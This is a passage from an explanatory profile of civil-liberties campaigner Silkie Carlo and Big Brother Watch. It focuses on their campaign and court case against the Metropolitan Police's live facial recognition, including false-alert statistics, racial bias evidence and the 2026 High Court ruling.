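Carlo's main article on AI in general, *AI is not just a future problem*, appeared in The Telegraph on 2 November 2023, during the AI Safety Summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park. She accepted that governments should consider the risk of advanced AI "escaping human control", but thought the summit was overlooking more urgent dangers, above all the police's use of AI to scan crowds. The policing minister had urged forces that same week to double their use of facial recognition. Carlo pointed out that no British law contained the words "facial recognition".

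As at Notting Hill, Carlo did not think better software would solve the problem. She wrote that "there is no safety in a world without liberty," and she now also argued that Britain cannot stand up to authoritarian states while it buys their methods of control.

Susannah Copson, not Carlo, wrote a companion piece published in City A.M. the next day, *We've had dangerous AI with us for decades*. She calls existential threats serious but says ministers were using them to avoid talking about faulty algorithms in policing, benefits and exam grading. She also argues that human rights and data protection laws are the best defence against future AI, and that the government was weakening both. Amnesty International UK made a similar complaint about the summit's priorities in *Sunak's AI Summit should consider possible discriminatory impact of the technology*.

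Many people who work on AI put the future risks first. Eastern Eye's *If Rishi Sunak wants to regulate AI* quotes a May 2023 statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. People who put these risks first reason that extinction can't be undone, whereas a court can stop an unlawful camera and Parliament can repeal a bad law, so precautions have to come before there are any victims.

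In her article, Carlo calls surveillance more urgent than extinction risks because it is already happening, but she does not compare how bad or how reversible the two dangers are. Her complaint about the government is stronger, because ministers could have worked on extinction risks and still passed a law on police cameras.

She made the same argument to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025, telling members that "the harms of AI are happening today". She gave the example of a Durham police tool that scored suspects' risk of reoffending, partly by postcode, to help decide whether to prosecute them or offer rehabilitation. She also cited a score used to allocate liver transplants, which she said had disadvantaged a young woman because of her age.

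Carlo acknowledged that some of her examples were automated decisions rather than AI. The distinction matters little to her argument, because she objects to public bodies making serious decisions by methods that people cannot see or challenge. She asked for an AI law like the European Union's, with stricter rules for riskier uses and bans on some, and said she was not against AI in general.

She did not talk to the committee about AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or about losing control of AI, though the chair raised uncontrollable AI in his closing remarks. She also mentioned neither subject in her public statements on the 2026 free speech campaign, so her brief concession in the Telegraph is still her clearest comment on loss of control.

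### Press, film and politics

Carlo often gives evidence to Parliament and has spoken to committees of the European Parliament and the German Bundestag. Big Brother Watch's *Media* shows her at the Home Affairs Committee in November 2025, when MPs were examining digital ID. She appears on BBC political programmes and writes regularly for the Telegraph and occasionally for the Guardian and the Mail. City A.M. lists 14 articles under her name.

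She has also appeared in two films, according to a copy of her Wikipedia entry. *Coded Bias* (2020), a documentary about bias in algorithms, features her work against facial recognition. *2073* (2024) mixes documentary footage with a story set in a future police state.

The most persistent political criticism of Big Brother Watch is that it belongs to the libertarian right. Cunliffe thought this might be unfair, but traced it to Elliott's other organisations, which were on the right, and to Big Brother Watch's former office at 55 Tufton Street, the London address of several right-wing think tanks. Carlo answered that she was politically unaligned and that civil liberties go beyond party politics. She noted that former Conservative leader Iain Duncan Smith and former Labour leader Jeremy Corbyn had both opposed vaccine passports.

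The group's choice of causes mostly supports her. Big Brother Watch has criticised the policing of Black Lives Matter and Extinction Rebellion protests and fought government plans to check benefit claimants' bank accounts. The 2026 report defends Peter Tatchell, whom police arrested over a placard at a pro-Palestine march, and two people arrested for anti-Islam signs at a rally led by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson. Its launch panel included the Labour MP Kim Johnson as well as David Davis.

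Big Brother Watch's audience is further to the right than its causes. Its *More than 60,000 arrested for speech offences in Britain, damning report reveals* (2026) collects coverage of that report from the Daily Mail, GB News and the Sun. Together with Carlo's Telegraph columns, this may help explain why the label has persisted since the group left its Tufton Street office.

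## The campaign and court case against live facial recognition

Four months after Carlo became director, Big Brother Watch began a national campaign against live facial recognition, which she had seen in use at the Notting Hill Carnival. The launch on 15 May 2018 got enough coverage for the Home Office (2018) to mention it on its media blog that day. The group set out its evidence in *Face Off: The Lawless Growth of Facial Recognition in UK policing* (2018), better known as *Face Off*.

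Big Brother Watch had sent more than 50 freedom of information requests. The Met told it the force's system had wrongly matched 102 people and correctly matched two, so over 98 per cent of its matches were false. Neither of the two was a wanted criminal. One should not have been on the watchlist, and the other was on a list connected with mental health. South Wales Police's system had wrongly matched 2,451 people, who made up 91 per cent of its matches. The force had made 15 arrests, but had also stopped 31 innocent people and asked them to prove who they were.

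Some of the sums in *Face Off* are careless. It says 0.005 per cent of South Wales matches led to an arrest, but the 15 arrests amount to about 0.6 per cent. Its headline average of 95 per cent false matches also gives the two forces equal weight, although South Wales had about 26 times as many matches. Pooling the matches gives 91 per cent, which would have supported the argument almost as well.

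The group also complained that police were using the cameras without any specific law. Home Office minister Nick Hurd had told Parliament in 2017 that no legislation regulated CCTV cameras with facial recognition. In *The Regulation of Face Identification Technology* (2018), the government's Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the group's report and agreed that clear legislation was needed in the public interest.

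By that autumn Big Brother Watch had taken the Met to court over its trials (Mitchell, 2018, *Face Facts*, PC Pro). But the first ruling on police use of LFR came in a separate case in Wales, which Ed Bridges brought with Liberty's support.

### The Essex review

The Met had commissioned an independent review of its trials, according to Security Matters. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six trials and published *London Met Police Trial of Facial Recognition Tech Report 2* in July 2019. They thanked Carlo and Paul Wiles, the Biometrics Commissioner who had commented on the carnival trial, in the acknowledgements.

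The system gave 42 alerts that Fussey and Murray could assess. Officers dismissed 16 as not credible and lost four people in the crowd. They stopped the other 22 people, 14 of whom the system had misidentified. That left eight alerts, or 19 per cent, that could be confirmed as correct. News reports gave the error rate as 81 per cent, which counts the four people lost in the crowd as mistakes. Even among the 22 people whose identity police checked, 64 per cent of the alerts were false.

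### Two ways to count mistakes

Campaigners usually divide the number of false alerts by the total number of alerts, which gives the false share of alerts. Police divide the same number by the total number of faces scanned, which gives the false alert rate.

In an invented example, cameras scan 100,000 faces and give 10 false alerts, a rate of 1 in 10,000. If the system also gives 5 correct alerts, 10 of its 15 alerts are false, or 67 per cent. If it gives 40 correct alerts, 10 of 50 are false, or 20 per cent. Innocent passers-by face the same risk of a false alert in both cases. The false share is lower in the second only because the system found more people on the watchlist.

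The false alert rate measures a passer-by's risk, while an officer deciding whether to trust an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are false. The two figures differed widely in British Transport Police's trial of LFR at London stations. By June 2026, the force had scanned over 330,000 faces and had one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). By September, it had spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 people, but the technology had not directly led to any arrests, Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

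The Met's results are much better. In the year to September 2025, it scanned more than three million faces, had 10 false alerts and made 962 arrests, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Officers did not stop four of the ten people and spoke to the others for less than five minutes each. The force's commissioner, Mark Rowley, put the total for the calendar year 2025 at 12 false alerts, also from over three million faces, according to Police Professional's *MPS wins judicial review over use of LFR* (2026). A six-month pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, then produced one false alert from 470,000 faces, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*.

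| Deployments | False alerts | False alert rate | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met, year to September 2025 | 10 | About 1 in 300,000 | About 1% or less |
| Croydon pilot, to March 2026 | 1 | About 1 in 470,000 | Under 1% |
| London stations, to June 2026 | 1 | About 1 in 330,000 | 100% |

The false shares for the Met and Croydon assume that each arrest began with a correct alert.

The claim in *Face Off* that nearly all the Met's alerts are wrong is therefore out of date. Part of the change may come from larger watchlists. The 2017 carnival list had about 500 images, while a recent one has around 15,000, so there are far more people to find.

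Big Brother Watch now puts more emphasis on the scale of the scanning. After the Met published its 2025 figures, Jasleen Chaggar called it alarming that police had scanned over three million people in London in a year, and said that most of those the system flagged were not wanted for arrest. A statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the official equality watchdog, counted 1,707,194 scans over 130 deployments up to May 2025. On average, the police identified about 0.06 per cent of the people on a watchlist, or roughly nine per deployment, which means about 1,400 scans for each person found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who those people are and how much scanning affects everyone else, and Carlo has always cared more about the effect on everyone else. At Notting Hill she had already argued that accurate cameras would be more dangerous, so her main objection still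 applies despite the Met's better figures.

### The evidence on racial bias

Eight of the Met's 10 false alerts in the year to September 2025 were for Black people. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. The sample was very small, but the claim about significance is hard to accept without knowing who walked past the cameras. If false alerts fell on faces at random and fewer than 44 per cent of those faces were Black, the chance of eight or more out of ten would be less than 1 in 40. About 14 per cent of Londoners were Black at the 2021 census, although the police don't put cameras in a representative sample of streets.

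Even a real imbalance would not prove that the software is worse at recognising Black faces. If Black people are over-represented on the watchlist, it contains more faces that a Black passer-by might resemble.

In 2018 Big Brother Watch complained that nobody had tested the software for such bias. The National Physical Laboratory tested it in 2023 and found no significant difference between ethnic groups at the settings the Met uses, but more false alerts for Black people at lower settings, where the system accepts weaker matches. Fussey has since argued that the test produced too few errors to show that the system is free of bias.

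### Shaun Thompson at London Bridge

Carlo told the High Court that she had monitored "countless" deployments since 2017. At one near London Bridge station in February 2024, she asked an officer why he had tried to stop someone with a covered face. The officer agreed that covering one's face was legal but called it "suspicious activity".

She was also near the station on 23 February 2024, when the system picked out Shaun Thompson. Thompson, a Black Londoner, volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that works with young people affected by violence. According to the judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the system had matched him with his brother, who had breached bail after being accused of seriously injuring Thompson. Officers doubted the match but questioned Thompson anyway, and threatened to arrest him when he refused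 to give fingerprints. He proved his identity with a picture of his passport on his phone.

Thompson and Carlo issued a claim against the Met on 24 May 2024. The force brought in a new LFR policy that September, and in November the claimants amended their case to challenge it. In December the Met agreed to pay Thompson a settlement, and the claimants dropped their complaints about the old policy.

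Carlo later said that the legal challenge had led the Met to change its policy. The Met had already decided on 14 March to hold a review, ten weeks before the claim. The lawsuit may still have influenced the result, since the force admitted in June that parts of the old policy were unclear. The payment to Thompson resulted more clearly from the case.

Carlo's own claim concerned a "chilling effect", when people give up lawful activities because they fear the consequences. She had stayed away from a republican demonstration at the King's coronation after the Met announced that it would use LFR, and she avoids the Notting Hill Carnival for the same reason. The Met did not dispute that she and Thompson counted as victims who could bring a human rights claim.

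### A question about discretion

The two judges were Lord Justice Holgate, who had also ruled on Liberty's challenge to the bulk powers, and Mrs Justice Farbey. They heard the case in January 2026 and gave judgment on 21 April.

The claimants argued only that the Met's policy left officers too much discretion, not that LFR was unlawful in principle or that the Met used it disproportionately. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a rule that interferes with privacy or protest must be clear enough that its scope does not depend on "the will of those who apply it". The claimants' argument was much narrower than Carlo's own objection to the cameras, but it had succeeded before.

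In the Bridges case in 2020, the Court of Appeal had found that South Wales Police's rules failed this test. The force could put people on a watchlist simply because it wanted intelligence about them, and it had no criteria for where to place the cameras. The judges did not rule out LFR. They thought the effect on people the system scanned but did not match was negligible, and they approved of the force's practice of deleting those scans almost instantly.

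The Met's new policy allows LFR in three situations:

| Permitted use | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Hotspots | In small areas that rank in the top quarter locally for crime or for rising crime, or where missing people are likely to be |
| Protective security | At critical infrastructure, such as Heathrow Airport in November 2025, or at public events where intelligence points to a threat, such as that year's carnival |
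| Specific intelligence | At a place where the police believe that a particular person they are looking for is likely to be |

Most of the dispute was about crime hotspots. The Met finds them by dividing London into hexagons 400 metres across and scoring each one on its crime record. It can also draw on "operational experience", which the claimants considered too vague.

Their expert, Martin Utley, a mathematician at University College London, estimated that hotspots could cover 47 per cent of London, and that the access routes around them could bring the total to 85 per cent. Hotspots can cover up to half the city because they include areas in the top quarter for either crime or growth in crime. The Met replied that hotspots covered 25 per cent, and that it could physically place cameras in only 7.6 per cent. When Utley limited his study to roads, his estimate was 62 per cent.

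### Why the claim failed

The judges found these percentages irrelevant, because the size of the area a rule covers does not show whether the rule is arbitrary. They also noted that the claimants' lawyers had never asked Utley to study how busy the hotspots were, even though the lawyers argued that the Met could choose almost any busy place.

The judges thought the policy restricted officers in several ways. Every deployment had to fit one of the three uses, the watchlist had to follow set criteria, and a senior officer had to decide that the benefits justified the intrusion, including any deterrent effect on protest. The judges read "operational experience" as the accumulated knowledge of the force rather than one officer's hunch. The claimants had not named any safeguard that the policy lacked. The judges concluded that the policy was very different from the rules in Bridges and dismissed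 the claim.

The claimants complained that the police could look for someone in a part of London where that person had no reason to be. The Met's barrister accepted that three of the five categories of people on a hotspot watchlist, including anyone wanted by the courts, need no connection with the area. The judges answered that adding these names did not intrude any further on innocent people. This part of their reasoning is less convincing, because each added face is another that a passer-by might resemble, as Thompson resembled his brother.

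The judges gave Carlo's evidence little weight. They accepted that she knew a great deal about how LFR worked in London, but held that most of her first witness statement was inadmissible opinion, because she was not an expert witness and "plainly adopts the role of an advocate". They refused to admit two later statements. They also excluded Utley's reports and a police statement that replied to him and Carlo.

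Much of what Carlo had seen on the street, such as poor signs and the treatment of people with covered faces, concerned how the Met applied its policy. Her years of observation could do little to help the case because it was about the policy's wording.

William Page of Birmingham Law School writes on Inforrm, a media law blog, that the judgment left much undecided. The court did not consider whether the Met needed to use LFR. It also did not properly test whether the cameras discriminate by race, because the claimants had "no more than faintly asserted" the point, which Page calls a missed opportunity. The judges did not decide whether the Met had reused watchlists in different places, although two lists of exactly the same size suggested it had.

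Thompson announced on the day of the ruling that he would appeal. Carlo said the appeal would try to limit LFR to "the most serious cases", a more modest aim than the ban her earlier arguments point towards. By early December 2026, there was no public report of permission to appeal or a hearing.

### Fixed cameras and handheld checks

Rowley called the judgment "a significant and important victory for public safety" and said that about 80 per cent of Londoners supported LFR. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, said there could be "no true liberty when people live in fear of crime". Carlo, by contrast, had written in the Telegraph in 2023 that there is no safety without liberty.

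The Met soon began to expand its use of live facial recognition. In June it announced fixed cameras, mounted on street furniture such as lampposts and monitored remotely, for the West End and Soho, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). It later chose Oxford Street for cameras in December. Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) reported Rowley's argument that policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals". Big Brother Watch wanted the force to stop until Parliament had passed a law.

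The Met's case relied on the Croydon pilot, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026 and led to 173 arrests, including some for kidnap and rape. Crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent compared with the same months a year earlier, according to UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders*. The arrests are a clear benefit, but the fall in crime is weak evidence that the cameras reduced crime. The Met reported one arrest every 35 minutes of deployment, so the cameras ran for only about 100 hours in six months, and a comparison with the previous year cannot rule out other causes.

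Croydon already had fixed cameras when the High Court ruled, but the judges declined to address the possible consequences of permanent systems, which they considered speculative.

In November 2026 the Met gave 100 officers a phone app for a six-month trial. An officer can photograph a suspect without consent and compare the picture with one million custody images, according to Crow's Nest's *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026). Unlike LFR, which scans a whole crowd, the app checks one person chosen by the officer. Big Brother Watch (2026) objected to the intrusion and the lack of consent. The source of the images is another concern, because police photograph people in custody before any conviction. When the group asked forces in 2018 how many innocent people were in their custody databases, none of the 35 that replied could say.

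### Immigration enforcement and shops

The Home Office also plans to use LFR for immigration enforcement, including administrative cases where nobody is suspected of a crime. Its policy documents set out safeguards, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026). Big Brother Watch opposes the expansion. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which represents EU citizens in the UK, warns that mistakes in immigration records could lead officials to flag people who have the right to be in the country. Better software would not prevent this, because it could identify someone correctly and still match them to a wrong record.

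Private companies decide who is on the watchlists used in shops. Facewatch, a British firm, supplies retailers with a system that alerts staff when someone on its watchlist walks in. People on the list may never have been charged with a crime. Sainsbury's began a trial with Facewatch in September 2025, saying it wanted to protect staff and customers from theft and violence. Big Brother Watch is asking supporters to email the supermarket and tell it to stop.

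The group's collection of press coverage includes a Financial Times story from March 2026 about a former police officer whom a shop's system wrongly flagged as a shoplifter. It is hard to tell how common such errors are, because retailers do not have to publish their false alerts as the Met does.

The High Court's ruling does not cover shops, since judicial review applies only to public bodies. But people can sue companies for invading their privacy, and the law firm CMS predicts in *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* that the court's reasoning will also apply to those claims.
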